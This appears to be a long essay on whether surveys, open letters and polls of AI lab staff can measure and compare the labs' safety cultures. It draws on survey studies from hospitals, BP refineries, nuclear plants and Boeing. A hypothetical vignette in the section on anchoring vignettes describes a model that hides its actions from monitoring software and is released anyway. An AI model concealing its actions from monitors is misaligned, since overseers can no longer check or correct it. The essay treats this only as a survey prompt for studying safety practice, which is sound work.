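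| Employer | Signatories in the copied list | Signatories in Trask's count | Share of LinkedIn headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not given | not given |

Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. Google's percentage is particularly doubtful because Trask divided the number of signatories by about 10,000 people, far fewer than Google employs, even though the signatories include staff from Google Cloud and other departments outside DeepMind.

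Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's. This fits the impression of Jacob Coxon, who signed six weeks before he resigned, that people at Anthropic take the stakes more seriously. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic hires people who worry about AI and that its chief executive and several co-founders signed. The organisers may also have had more friends there. None of this would make Anthropic's tests more thorough or its managers more willing to delay a launch.

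Signing the letter required little courage at Anthropic or OpenAI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington* and Mowshowitz report that both companies officially endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter criticised no lab, and it did not ask any company to slow down at the time, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The Right to Warn letter, which did accuse the companies, attracted thirteen signatories, nearly half of them anonymous. In the July 2026 copy of the endorsed letter, 24% of signatories withheld their names.

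Even 24% is a lot for a letter that management approved of. The list gives anonymous signatories' employers, so a researcher could compare how often signatories at each lab hid their names. That rate might be a better clue to safety culture than the number of signatures, since it would reflect how freely people think they can speak. It would still miss everyone too nervous to sign. xAI's absence could mean that its staff weren't worried, were afraid, or weren't sent the letter.

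A letter can also make speaking easier by showing worried employees that others share their concerns. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes staff who wrote in support of Anthropic in early 2026, warning that the government's pressure would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". By the same logic, early signatures encourage later ones, so a small initial difference in the number of signatures from two labs could grow into a large one.

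### Anonymous polls

A poll can reach people who would neither sign a letter nor talk to a reporter, if it asks the right people. The figure that 82% of AI workers stay quiet about safety, which circulated in October 2026, comes from a Movchan Agency survey described in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). Of those who had kept quiet, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% said they feared losing equity.

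The survey question was broader than the headline suggests. Respondents said they had stayed silent in an internal meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Someone who once let an exaggerated sales demonstration pass for that reason would count. "AI workers" is also a broad term, since thousands of companies now build products on other companies' models. It is unclear how many people answered, how the agency found them, or whether any worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Until this is known, the 82% figure can't be used to describe or rank the labs.

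*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. They were giving an opinion on the industry's speed rather than on any one lab.

It is hard to poll the right people anonymously, because the pollster must exclude impostors without learning who anyone is. To screen them out, AIWI's survey of lab employees asks about trivial details that only an insider would know.

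Even if a poll reached every lab, its results would depend on who replied. Suppose that 60% of worried employees reply but only 30% of the rest do. Lab A, where 300 of 1,000 employees are worried, would have 180 worried replies and 210 others, so 46% of its staff would appear worried instead of 30%. Lab B, where 100 of 1,000 are worried, would appear to have 18% instead of 10%. Both figures are too high, but Lab A still correctly appears to have the larger share of worried staff. If Lab A's worried employees distrust the promise of anonymity and only 10% of them reply, it would have 30 worried replies out of 240, or 12.5%, and would wrongly appear to have a smaller share than Lab B.

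## How do other industries survey safety culture, and can the scores be compared?

Airlines, hospitals and oil refineries have also had to find out what employees think about safety when many would rather not say. Researchers in these industries ask everyone in a workplace the same questions instead of waiting for people to come forward. They count how many reply, and check that the questions measure what they are meant to before relying on the answers.

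### Writing the questions and choosing who answers

One of the best-known hospital surveys began in aviation. Researchers had found that most airline accidents involved breakdowns in things like teamwork, leadership and speaking up, so they wrote a questionnaire about crew members' attitudes to them. Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues (2006), in *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, describe how they adapted it for medicine. They kept the quarter of its statements that also worked in hospitals, wrote more than 100 new ones with the help of healthcare staff, and cut the total to 60 after trials. The result fits on two sides of one sheet and takes 10 to 15 minutes. Staff mark how far they agree, on a five-point scale, with statements such as these from the version for intensive care units (ICUs):

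- "I would feel safe being treated here as a patient."
- "In this ICU, it is difficult to discuss errors."
- "Hospital management does not knowingly compromise the safety of patients."

Agreeing with the statement about errors is a bad sign, so the researchers reverse its score. Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements stops someone who ticks "agree" for every statement from giving their hospital a perfect score.

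Sexton's team invited everyone, from senior doctors to ward clerks, who had worked in a unit for at least a month and affected or was affected by its working environment. It got back 10,843 of 16,184 questionnaires, a response rate of 67%. Nobody can calculate a response rate for an online survey that anyone can fill in. If 200 people say in an open survey that they are worried, they could be most of a lab's safety staff or a small fraction of its workforce.

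The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality has its own hospital survey, with 42 statements and questions on 12 aspects of safety culture, such as whether staff feel that their mistakes are held against them. Its designers checked how people understood a draft, tried it on 1,437 staff at 21 hospitals and dropped the items that performed badly. *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture* (Sorra and Dyer, 2010) tested the final version on answers from 50,513 people at 331 hospitals. It found one weak statement, "We use more agency/temporary staff than is best for patient care", which was only loosely related to the others about staffing. The paper recommended keeping the statement because staffing matters so much to patients.

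Researchers can write the questions carefully and still not control who answers them. Hospitals volunteered their results for this database, and about a quarter of them had surveyed only selected staff or departments. Response rates averaged 55% but ranged from 6% to 100%. Comparing a hospital where 6% replied with one where everybody did would be unwise, because the 6% could easily be the angriest staff or the managers' friends.

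### From answers to a score

Sexton and colleagues score a unit by the percentage of its staff who give favourable answers. They call one person's attitude an opinion and the staff's combined attitudes a climate.

A single score for a whole organisation can obscure large differences between its parts. About one in five of the staff surveyed said it was difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care, but the figure was zero in some clinical areas and 50% in others. The same researchers had generally found more variation between the fleets and departments of one airline than between airlines. If AI labs are similar, a job seeker should care at least as much about which team they would join as about which company.

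An average is only useful for comparing organisations if the answers depend to some extent on where people work. Researchers measure this with an intraclass correlation, known as ICC(1), which is the share of all the variation in answers that lies between organisations:

> ICC(1) = variance between organisations ÷ (variance between organisations + variance within them)

ICC(1) is 0 when knowing where someone works doesn't help predict their answers, and 1 when colleagues always agree and all the disagreement is between organisations. Values between 0.05 and 0.20 are typical, according to *Development and psychometric properties of a questionnaire to assess barriers to feeding*, a study of intensive care units. Sorra and Dyer found an average of 0.10 for hospital units and 0.05 for whole hospitals, so about 95% of the variation was among people at the same hospital.

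ICC(1) is also the reliability of one person's answer as a measure of their organisation. If labs resemble hospitals, a single randomly chosen employee's rating has a reliability of about 0.05, which is close to useless for ranking companies. Yet the public usually hears from insiders one at a time. This figure doesn't apply to an insider's report of a specific event, such as a launch that went ahead before a test was finished, because that is a different kind of evidence.

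Averaging helps because individual quirks cancel out. If *k* people at each organisation answer, the reliability of their average is:

> reliability of the average = k × ICC(1) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

With an ICC(1) of 0.10, the average of ten people's scores has a reliability of 10 × 0.10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.10) = 1 ÷ 1.9, or 0.53. With fifty people, the reliability is 5 ÷ 5.9, or 0.85.

| People answering at each organisation | ICC(1) = 0.05 | ICC(1) = 0.10 | ICC(1) = 0.20 |
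|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The intensive care study counted an average as usable if its reliability was above 0.60. *Effects of Hierarchical Unit Culture and Power Distance Orientation on Nurses' Silence* reported an ICC(1) of 0.15 and a reliability of 0.70, which the formula gives for about 13 nurses per unit. If the ICC(1) for labs were 0.05, the lower hospital figure, a survey would need about 29 people from each lab to reach 0.60.

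That is surprisingly few, but the calculation assumes that the 29 are a random sample of the lab's staff, not, for example, friends of one organiser. There are also only a handful of leading labs, and five organisations are too few to estimate ICC(1) with much precision, so a researcher would have to take a plausible value from elsewhere, as this example does.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Sorra and Dyer find that people's answers to the survey depend partly on where they work, and conclude that it measures "group culture", as intended, and not just individual attitudes. But colleagues may also answer alike because they share loyalty to a popular boss or have heard the same rumour, which could produce the same statistics as a shared experience of how their workplace treats safety.

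Suppose that true safety climate has a variance of 1 between labs, and answers have a variance of 9 within each lab. ICC(1) is then 1 ÷ 10, or 0.10, and the average of fifty people's answers has a reliability of 0.85. Now suppose that each lab's staff also share a bias. At one lab everyone rates safety a little high because the founders keep telling them how careful they are, and at another everyone rates it low after a round of layoffs. If these biases also have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to the true climate, the variance between labs doubles to 2. ICC(1) rises to 2 ÷ 11, or 0.18, and the reliability of the fifty-person average rises to 0.92.

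The survey has improved by the usual standard but has become much worse at ranking labs. Without the biases, 85% of the variation in the labs' average scores reflected real differences in climate. With them, the share falls to 1 ÷ (2 + 9/50), or 46%. Even with unlimited respondents, it could not exceed 50%.

### Tall in one country, short in another

The reference-group effect can distort scores even when nobody is biased. *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) illustrates it with height. (A Likert scale runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".) Suppose men average 5 feet 8 inches in one country and 6 feet in another. A man of 5 feet 9 in the first country feels fairly tall, while a man of 5 feet 11 in the second feels fairly short. If a survey asks both whether they are tall, the shorter man will score higher.

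The bigger the real difference between two groups, the more their standards are likely to differ, so this kind of question tends to hide the difference the researcher wants to find. Experts on both cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, meaning that they give more weight to the group's goals. But when Heine and colleagues compared the two populations' answers on the usual scales, this difference did not appear. The expected difference was larger when the researchers manipulated whom people compared themselves with. Differences were also larger between people of different cultural backgrounds living in the same country, who presumably compared themselves with more similar neighbours, than between people in different countries.

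*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, a later paper, questions whether the effect is so serious. It tested the effect with two large international surveys that asked people about their social and economic status. If people compared themselves only with others in their own country, the average answer should be about the same in rich and poor countries, but people in richer countries consistently rated themselves higher. This is good evidence that comparisons don't always fail. But most people have some idea of how the rest of the world lives, if only from television, whereas an engineer at Google DeepMind has no comparable view of how Meta handles a failed safety test. It seems safer for anyone surveying labs to test for the effect than to assume it is absent.

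Statisticians have a more general requirement, called measurement invariance. A questionnaire meets it if people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Researchers first check whether answers to the same statements are correlated in every group, then whether each statement is as closely related to the underlying attitude in one group as in another, and finally whether people with the same attitude give the same average answer to each statement in every group. Comparing two groups' averages is justified only if the questionnaire passes all three checks.

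For instance, suppose a survey of lab staff includes the statement "It is easy to get a release postponed." Postponing a release is routine at a lab that ships a small update every week, but at a lab with two huge launches a year, it might be very expensive and make the news. Staff could answer differently even if both labs took safety equally seriously. If answers to the other statements were similar at the two labs, this one would stand out, and the researchers could drop it.

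Sexton and colleagues wrote that they had not been able to test whether their questionnaire works the same way across countries or types of job. They still concluded that it would allow valid comparisons between hospitals and between types of caregiver, which goes further than their analysis.

Even a full set of tests could not distinguish a lab with a worse safety climate from one whose staff apply a stricter standard to every statement, because either would lower all the answers together. To tell them apart, researchers need something outside the questionnaire that stays the same for everyone.

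### A fictional lab as a measuring stick

*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide by the political scientist Gary King, mentions that researchers can compare what people say about voting with public records of who voted. No public record shows how much a lab's managers care about safety, so a survey of labs would have to include its own standard for comparing answers.

In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed using anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents rate themselves and then the imaginary people on the same scale. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, any difference in how two groups rate them should come from how the groups use the scale, and researchers can correct for that.

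The correction can reverse a result. King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico about political efficacy, roughly how much say they feel they have in what their government does. China scored higher on the uncorrected answers, but Mexico scored higher after the researchers used the vignettes to adjust for Chinese respondents' lower standard for what counts as having a say. *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, a post on a Harvard blog, adds that the method can be cheap because only some respondents need to see the vignettes.

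Lab staff could rate a vignette like this one:

> *A lab plans to release a new model on Tuesday. On Friday a test suggests that the model sometimes hides what it is doing from the software that monitors it. The engineer who ran the test asks for a week to investigate. Her manager gives her the weekend. By Monday night she has found no cause, and the lab releases the model on schedule, with a line in the system card saying that the investigation continues. From 0 to 10, how well does this lab treat safety when it conflicts with other goals?*

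Suppose that employees of Lab A give the fictional lab a 3 and their own lab a 5, while employees of Lab B give the fictional lab a 6 and their own a 7. Although Lab B's raw score is two points higher, Lab A is probably the more careful of the two, because its employees rate it two points above the fictional lab and Lab B's employees rate theirs only one point above. Subtraction is a crude correction, since a point may not mean the same everywhere on the scale. A real survey would use several vignettes, from a reckless lab to a very cautious one, so that researchers could see where respondents place their own lab among them.

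The method assumes that people judge the fictional lab and their own by the same standard, but loyal employees may not. They may call the manager in the story irresponsible, yet excuse the same behaviour at work by saying the circumstances were unusual. The vignette would correct for their general strictness but not for their leniency towards their employer. It could even add to the bias by making a lab look excellent because its staff are strict about everyone else. Some employees might also recognise their own company in the story.

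Factual questions avoid part of this problem because the answers depend little on each respondent's own standard. For example, a survey could ask "In the past six months, did your team release a model before finishing a planned safety test?" instead of "Does your lab take safety seriously?" Heine and colleagues note that objective answer scales work better when groups have different standards. But employees can only answer factual questions about things they were in a position to see, so the survey should also let them say they don't know.

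### Five refineries, one questionnaire

The oil company BP provides an unusually good example of a comparison between sites. On 23 March 2005, an accident at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel. BP set up the panel and paid for it, as the board's chairman acknowledged in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*. The panel is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James A. Baker III. Its report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) covers all five of BP's US refineries.

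The panel wanted to measure process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks rather than slips and falls. BP had wrongly taken its improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was fine too. The panel found no existing questionnaire that suited its purpose, so it wrote 65 statements of its own. Workers could agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree, disagree, or mark "?" if they did not know or had no opinion.

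A consulting firm gave the questionnaire to staff and contractors at all five refineries in the same two weeks of May 2006, on paper or online. It allowed one submission per worker, and the panel promised not to report results for any group of fewer than 15 people. Of 10,298 workers, 7,451 (72%) took part. Participation ranged from 65% at Whiting, Indiana, to 76% at Texas City.

For its main comparison, the panel used only employees whose jobs probably brought them into contact with process hazards, such as operators, maintenance technicians and engineers. This is how they answered three of the statements:

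| Favourable answers | Toledo | Texas City | Whiting | Carson | Cherry Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culture encourages people to raise process safety concerns | 67% | 72% | 87% | 86% | 95% |
| Workers do bother to report minor incidents and near misses | 56% | 47% | 62% | 54% | 77% |
| Short-term financial goals do not compromise process safety | 54% | 56% | 69% | 80% | 83% |

Cherry Point, in Washington State, ranks first on every statement, but the order of the other refineries varies. Carson is second on the statement about financial goals but fourth on the one about reporting, and either Toledo or Texas City comes last. A ranking based on any one of these statements would correctly put Cherry Point first but might mislead readers about the others.

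In addition to the survey, the panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people and visited every site. From the interviews, they judged the safety culture to be very strong at Cherry Point, generally positive at Carson, mixed but improving at Whiting, weak at Toledo, and very poor for a long time but apparently improving at Texas City. The same people assessed all five sites, which no group of employees could have done, so differences in local standards probably don't explain the gap between the best and worst sites.

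They also needed the interviews because even a 72% response rate leaves some doubt about the results. About 74% of Cherry Point's workers and 71% of Toledo's took part. Suppose, as a rough test, that the figures on raising concerns held for everyone who replied. If every worker who didn't reply would have answered unfavourably at Cherry Point and favourably at Toledo, the true figures would be about 71% and 77%, putting Toledo ahead. Nothing suggests that this happened, and it is very unlikely. But the labs may differ by much less than these two refineries, and a survey of them might have a much lower response rate.

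The panel found instances of people tolerating serious departures from safe practice at all five refineries, including Cherry Point, despite its high score. Workers at Cherry Point described themselves as a family, and that kind of loyalty could push everyone's answers up together. The refinery's contractors were also much less positive than its managers. Only 39% of contractors rejected the statement that process safety came second to production in their work group, compared with 94% of maintenance managers. Anyone comparing labs would have to decide whether to include contractors, such as the people who label training data, and do the same at every lab.

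The panel acknowledged that it couldn't say whether BP's refineries were perceived as better or worse than other companies', because nobody outside BP had taken the survey. It also had no earlier results to show whether BP's refineries were improving. It treated the answers as perceptions, not facts. The survey took place more than a year after the explosion, so it can't show whether workers' answers beforehand would have given any warning.

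### What lab employees have been asked

At least one survey has been designed for AI lab employees. In 2026 AIWI, a whistleblower support group, opened an anonymous survey to staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The core questions take about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. The questions cover what concerns employees know of, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns, and where someone could report them.

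The answers to these questions could show whether labs' internal channels work, but the survey differs from the Baker Panel's in ways that would make a ranking unreliable. AIWI has no list of the labs' employees, so it has to recruit volunteers and can't calculate a response rate for each company. People who seek out a whistleblower group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the difference may be larger at some labs than at others. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer.

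Protecting respondents also makes it harder to check who they are. AIWI tells employees that it does "no metadata collection", but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to catch impostors. It may mean different kinds of data, but the apparent contradiction could still put off an employee who already fears being identified. The Baker Panel had an easier task because BP let it into the refineries and workers could fill in a paper form on site.

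AIWI tells potential respondents that it does "not compare or rank companies", so they can't help or hurt their employer by making it look better or worse. This is sensible, because employees who expect a ranking have a reason to flatter their own lab, especially if they own shares in it. AIWI's policy largely removes that reason, and a survey designed to rank the labs would bring it back. AIWI says it will publish a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

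No published survey appears to have put the same questions about safety climate to all the staff, or a random sample of them, at two or more labs. The Future of Life Institute sends its questionnaire to the companies themselves, not to a sample of their staff. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), published in TIME, describes a report commissioned by the US government that found significant worries about safety among workers at some of the leading labs. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't provide scores for comparing labs.

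Such a survey would take only about 63 hours of staff time in total if 50 randomly chosen people at each of five labs spent 15 minutes each. If labs vary about as much as hospitals or hospital units do, the labs' average scores would have a reliability of between 0.72 and 0.85, before accounting for shared bias. The hard part is getting the companies to take part, because an outsider can't draw a random sample without their help.

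The Baker Panel printed its whole refinery questionnaire in its report, so any company could have used it and supplied the outside comparison that the panel lacked. For *The impact of the BP baker report* (2011), Rodriguez and colleagues surveyed 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list two years after the panel's report. Respondents knew the report, thought it important and believed that its findings applied to plants beyond Texas City, but they said that few organisations had given the questionnaire to their own workers.

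## Do employees' judgments predict accidents and misconduct elsewhere?

Staff can agree about safety and still be wrong. To check their judgments, researchers need outcomes they can count, such as the injuries factories record, the emergency shutdowns nuclear plants report, and the violations regulators publish.

### Injuries at work

Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) pooled earlier studies of safety climate and accidents, and found that a better climate went with fewer accidents. Across 27 samples, the average correlation between each worker's own view of safety and accidents was −0.14. Across 13 others, the correlation between the average view of a work group or site and its accident record was −0.39.

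To see what such numbers are worth, imagine picking two workplaces at random and betting that the one with the better climate score has fewer injuries. If scores and injuries both roughly follow a bell curve and their correlation has size *r*, the chance of winning is:

> chance of winning = ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

A correlation of 0.39 wins 63% of such bets, and a coin toss would win 50%.

Group averages of safety ratings correlate more strongly with accidents than individual ratings do, partly because averaging reduces noise and partly because injuries are so rare that most workers have none, even in unsafe workplaces. The correlation doesn't seem to arise from pessimistic workers rating safety lower and also reporting more injuries. For groups, it was −0.42 when accidents came from medical or official records but −0.21 when workers reported their own, though only two samples used self-reports.

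Many of these studies counted injuries that happened before the survey. Someone who saw a colleague break an arm last month will probably rate safety lower this month, so these studies may mostly measure how accidents change opinions. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore separated them from studies that counted injuries after the survey. Group safety climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24, while earlier injuries predicted later climate slightly better, at −0.29.

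| What researchers compared | Correlation | Bets won |
|---|---|---|
| One worker's view and accidents (Christian and colleagues) | −0.14 | 54% |
| A group's average view and accidents (Christian and colleagues) | −0.39 | 63% |
| A group's average view and later injuries (Beus and colleagues) | −0.24 | 58% |
| Earlier injuries and a group's later view (Beus and colleagues) | −0.29 | 59% |

These figures are slightly higher than the correlations observed, because both teams adjusted them upwards to allow for imperfect questionnaires. The order of the last two rows is also uncertain, because an earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found a stronger correlation when the survey came first, although it combined results for individuals and groups. Climate does seem to predict later injuries, but weakly. The −0.24 comes from only 11 samples, which varied so much that the true relationship may be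 zero or reversed in some workplaces.

Remarks about AI labs have the same timing problem. If an insider calls a lab careless the week after a public scandal, the remark may add little to what listeners could already infer from the scandal.

Beus and colleagues also found that predictions weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods. The studies that surveyed workers before counting injuries followed workplaces for about nine months on average, and many AI labs change much more in that time than workplaces such as sawmills do. The most dependable predictor among the survey topics was whether workers thought management was committed to safety (−0.30). That is encouraging for anyone studying labs, since insiders often talk about management's commitment.

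### Sixty-three nuclear plants

Injury studies mostly concern slips, cuts and falls. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) offers a closer parallel to the labs. It covers 63 American nuclear power sites, 97% of those operating. Two of its authors worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the third for the industry's safety body, which owns the survey data.

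In the summer of 2010 the survey's organisers invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site, including long-term contractors. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. They rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers compared each site's average with eleven measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

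| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that suggest wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| – of these, findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| – of these, findings about spotting and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring weaknesses the NRC thought the site was handling poorly | −0.23 | −0.26* |
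| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The asterisks mark statistically significant correlations, which chance alone would rarely produce. Of the 22 correlations, 13 are significant, six in the first year and seven in the second. Chance alone would produce about one. The measures overlap, so these aren't 13 independent results, but the pattern is hard to dismiss as chance. Three measures had significant correlations in both years: unplanned shutdowns, chemical impurities, and findings about spotting and fixing problems.

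Staff who think badly of their plant's safety are presumably also the ones who make allegations to the NRC, so a correlation between the survey and allegations may partly reflect the same opinion measured twice. Reactor shutdowns and chemical impurities are better tests because they don't have this problem.

The accident rate, the measure closest to those in the injury studies, was the only one never significantly related to the survey. This doesn't prove that there is no relationship, because with 63 sites a correlation needs to be about 0.25 to be significant, and the 2011 correlation fell just short. The researchers suggest that accident rates may be less relevant to a plant's safety culture than the other measures are.

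Some questions predicted allegations much better than others. Sites where staff described a "questioning attitude", for example by saying that personnel promptly report problems, had fewer allegations both that year (−0.41) and the next (−0.48). Statements about the respondent's own sense of responsibility predicted very little, because nearly everybody agreed with them (the average was 6.54 out of 7). Asking engineers at AI labs whether they personally care about safety would therefore probably reveal little.

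The study also allows a rough estimate of how well one insider's opinion predicts shutdowns. Its statistics imply that about 6% of the variation in answers lay between sites, close to the figure for whole hospitals. A site's average score correlated at −0.27 with shutdowns the following year, so picking the higher-scoring of two sites would correctly predict which would have fewer shutdowns about 59% of the time. With answers from only one randomly chosen employee at each site, the correlation would shrink to about −0.07, and the prediction would be right 52% of the time.

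### Reviews on Glassdoor

Unlike surveys, anonymous employee reviews on the website Glassdoor don't need the employer's cooperation. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) used these reviews to predict corporate misconduct. They looked for words that appeared more often in reviews of companies that later committed violations than in reviews of similar companies that did not. They combined these words into a risk index and tested it on cases they had not used to build it.

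The index improved predictions even after the researchers controlled for a company's size, financial performance, industry, press coverage and past violations. It also added information that Glassdoor's star ratings lacked, so it was measuring more than unhappiness. It was most useful for longer-term risks, especially at companies with little history of misconduct, and it predicted later complaints by whistleblowers. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate violations, the telling words included "favoritism", "hostile", "strict" and "meritocracy".

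Campbell and Shang argue that employees see the conditions that lead to misconduct, such as Wells Fargo's aggressive sales targets, long before the public learns of the misconduct, in that case two million fake accounts. The reviewers therefore did not need to know of any crime for their reviews to help predict misconduct. Few readers would take one complaint about favouritism as a warning of fraud, but the prediction comes from combining reviews, each of which describes a small part of the company.

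Employees as a group also know things about their company's finances. *What Do Employees Know?* (Huang, Li and Markov, 2020) studied Glassdoor users' forecasts of how their company would do over the next six months. The average forecast predicted later operating performance and was more informative when it came from a larger and more varied group of employees. It predicted bad news better than good news. *Information Dispersion Across Employees and Stock Returns* (Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu, 2020) found that even ordinary employees' job moves predict a company's share returns. Departures from an AI lab may likewise be informative, though perhaps about the lab's prospects rather than its safety.

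Some employees know more about misconduct than others. *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* reports that employees' ratings of their company fell while financial misconduct was still under way. The drop was mostly among older employees, those working in the company's headquarters state, and those likely to be managers. Other employees may have learned of the misconduct only when the public did. So although managers give rosier answers about safety, as noted earlier, they can still be reliable witnesses to some problems. For example, if a lab's executives met and overruled a safety test, the people in that meeting would know first.

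The method can't easily be copied for AI labs. *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*, a consultant's blog post, puts the sample at more than 4,000 public companies between 2008 and 2016. The researchers needed that many to learn which words predicted misconduct. An analyst could apply the finished index to reviews of OpenAI or Anthropic, but words that predict ordinary corporate violations might not predict how dangerous an AI model is.

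### Five weeks before the blowout

Employees can also give a clear warning that changes nothing. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. The rig's owner, Transocean, had commissioned a confidential safety culture survey from the inspection company Lloyd's Register. Two inspectors visited between 12 and 16 March and held focus groups and interviews with at least 40 workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman, citing a New York Times report.

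Workers said they "often saw unsafe behaviors on the rig", and many feared reprisals if they reported mistakes. They also thought drilling took priority over planned maintenance. The Times story, carried by the Bend Bulletin as *Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (2010), reports that a separate equipment assessment supported the complaint about maintenance. The assessment found that key parts of the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency, had not been fully inspected since 2000, although guidelines called for a full inspection every three to five years.

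Yet the same survey rated the rig "relatively strong" on core safety management (Kane, 2010, *Workers on ‘doomed’ BP rig feared reprisal for reporting safety issues*). Someone who saw only that overall rating would have been reassured. The useful information was in the specific complaints, especially the one about maintenance, which anyone with access to the inspection records could have checked in an afternoon.

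The workers' complaints don't show that they predicted the disaster. The public read them only because the rig blew up, and a survey from a rig without an accident would not have been leaked. Lloyd's Register also studied other Transocean rigs. Energy Voice, a trade publication, covered its findings on four of them, including that nearly 40% of workers thought the purpose of accident investigations was to find someone to blame. If crews on the other rigs complained about as much as the Deepwater Horizon's crew, the survey showed that Transocean had problems but could not have singled out the Deepwater Horizon.

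Injury records were no better at predicting major accidents. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean had concentrated on preventing injuries to workers rather than blowouts, and had all but ignored the lessons of two recent near misses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). BP had already mistaken its injury rates for a guide to the risk of major accidents before the Texas City explosion. Even a survey that predicts minor injuries accurately may be little help in predicting a major accident.

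### What Boeing's surveys didn't fix

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, the US Congress required an expert review of the company's safety culture. The panel's report, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published in February 2024, drew on seven surveys, more than 250 interviews and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The panel observed a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture.

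Boeing had described safety as its highest priority, but the panel wrote that the documents, survey responses and interviews "did not provide objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" that matched this description, as quoted by The Air Current. Staff also doubted that they could speak up without retaliation. Interviewees distrusted the anonymity of Boeing's reporting programme, Speak Up, and preferred to go to their managers, according to Axios' *Review finds "disconnect" between Boeing management and staff on safety* (2024). The panel feared that confusion over how to report concerns would discourage people from reporting them.

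The review came years after the crashes, so it cannot count as a prediction of them. In January 2024, a few weeks before the report appeared, a panel covering a door-sized opening in the fuselage of another 737 Max blew out in flight. The experts had probably gathered much of their evidence by then, since they had worked for about a year, but their task did not include examining particular incidents. The FAA acted on their findings and agreed with all 53 recommendations.

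Like the Baker Panel at BP, the experts studied only one company, so their evidence doesn't show whether Boeing or Airbus is more careful.

### Does any of this carry over to AI labs?

Researchers validated these surveys in industries with many workplaces and frequent, countable harm. The catastrophes that worry people at AI labs have not happened, and only a few companies could cause them. If surveys of labs predicted incidents about as well as the nuclear survey predicted shutdowns, a researcher would need about 105 labs to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the relationship. With five labs, only a correlation stronger than about 0.88 would be statistically significant. Morrow and colleagues mention a study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations that found correlations in the expected direction but had too few installations to establish them.

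Waiting for more data would help little. Suppose a careless lab has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 1% chance. The chance that neither would cause one in ten years is still 67%. Until one did, an insider who had ranked the labs correctly would look no better than one who had ranked them the wrong way round.

The usual reply is that researchers can count near misses and breaches of procedure instead of accidents. Nuclear regulators already do this, because reactor accidents are far too rare to show which plants are getting worse. According to Insurance Journal (2012), the Chemical Safety Board similarly argued that timely checks of critical equipment and crews' responses to trouble in the well would be better indicators of safety on oil rigs than injuries. An AI lab could count launches that went ahead before a planned test was finished, security flaws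 left open past their deadline, and alerts from monitoring software that nobody investigated.

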